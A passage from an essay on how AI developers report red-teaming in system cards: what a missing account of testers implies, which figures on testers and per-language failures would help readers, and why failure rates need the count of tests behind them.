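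A reasonable objection to this is that, in practice, the reader doesn't know that the teams are the same. A developer that admits its testers were skewed certainly had a skewed team, while a silent developer might have recruited a very varied one, so the reader could expect slightly better testing from the silent developer.

If a developer doesn't publish figures on who tested its model, that is weak evidence that the figures would not have impressed anyone. A developer whose testers are spread evenly across thirty countries has good reason to say so, because publishing the fact is easy and makes the company look good. Ren and colleagues note that organisations have strong reasons to keep red-teaming results to themselves because of the risk to their reputation, and an unflattering list of testers carries the same risk. The evidence is weak because a developer may also be bound by confidentiality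 or may never have collected the figures.

When a system card doesn't say who tested the model, a fair rule is to assume what OpenAI admitted about GPT-4, that most testers had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and backgrounds in universities or industry. For stereotypes and elections, the discount is then the same whether a card includes this admission or omits it. For nerve agents, a card that includes it may get a smaller discount, because the reader knows that its testers had the relevant training. Counts of countries and languages reduce the discount only if they show how many testers worked on the harm in question.

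### Figures that would reduce the discount

A developer could spare readers most of this guesswork by publishing a few figures:

- the share of testers who live in the most common country, and in the three most common
- the share of testers without a university degree
- the number of prompts and failures for each kind of harm in each language
- the number of people who wrote prompts or judged answers in each language, and how many of them live where people speak it
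- the important subjects that the developer knows nobody tested

The last item comes from Feffer and Sinha, who found no standard for reporting on red teaming and proposed a bank of questions for those who run it. The questions cover how varied the team is, how its expertise is distributed and what blind spots it may have. A company could keep its answers private, but the five items above are short enough for any system card.

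Numbers of prompts and failures are useful only if the developer explains what it counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported failure rate of 0 per cent may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor a rule for rounding. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to an answer worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The card therefore gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive one answer at a time and would want to know the rate per answer.

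In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields and argues that developers already hold most of the required information. None of the fields covers where the testers lived, what they had studied or which languages they used, so a developer could complete the template and still leave out the facts that matter most for tests involving stereotypes and elections.

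Privacy is a minor obstacle to reporting the number of testers, because the developer could write "fewer than five" where only one or two people worked in a language. For Hindi, the invented card would need only one line saying that fewer than five testers, none of them living in India, tried 30 prompts, found no failures and tested nothing on caste.
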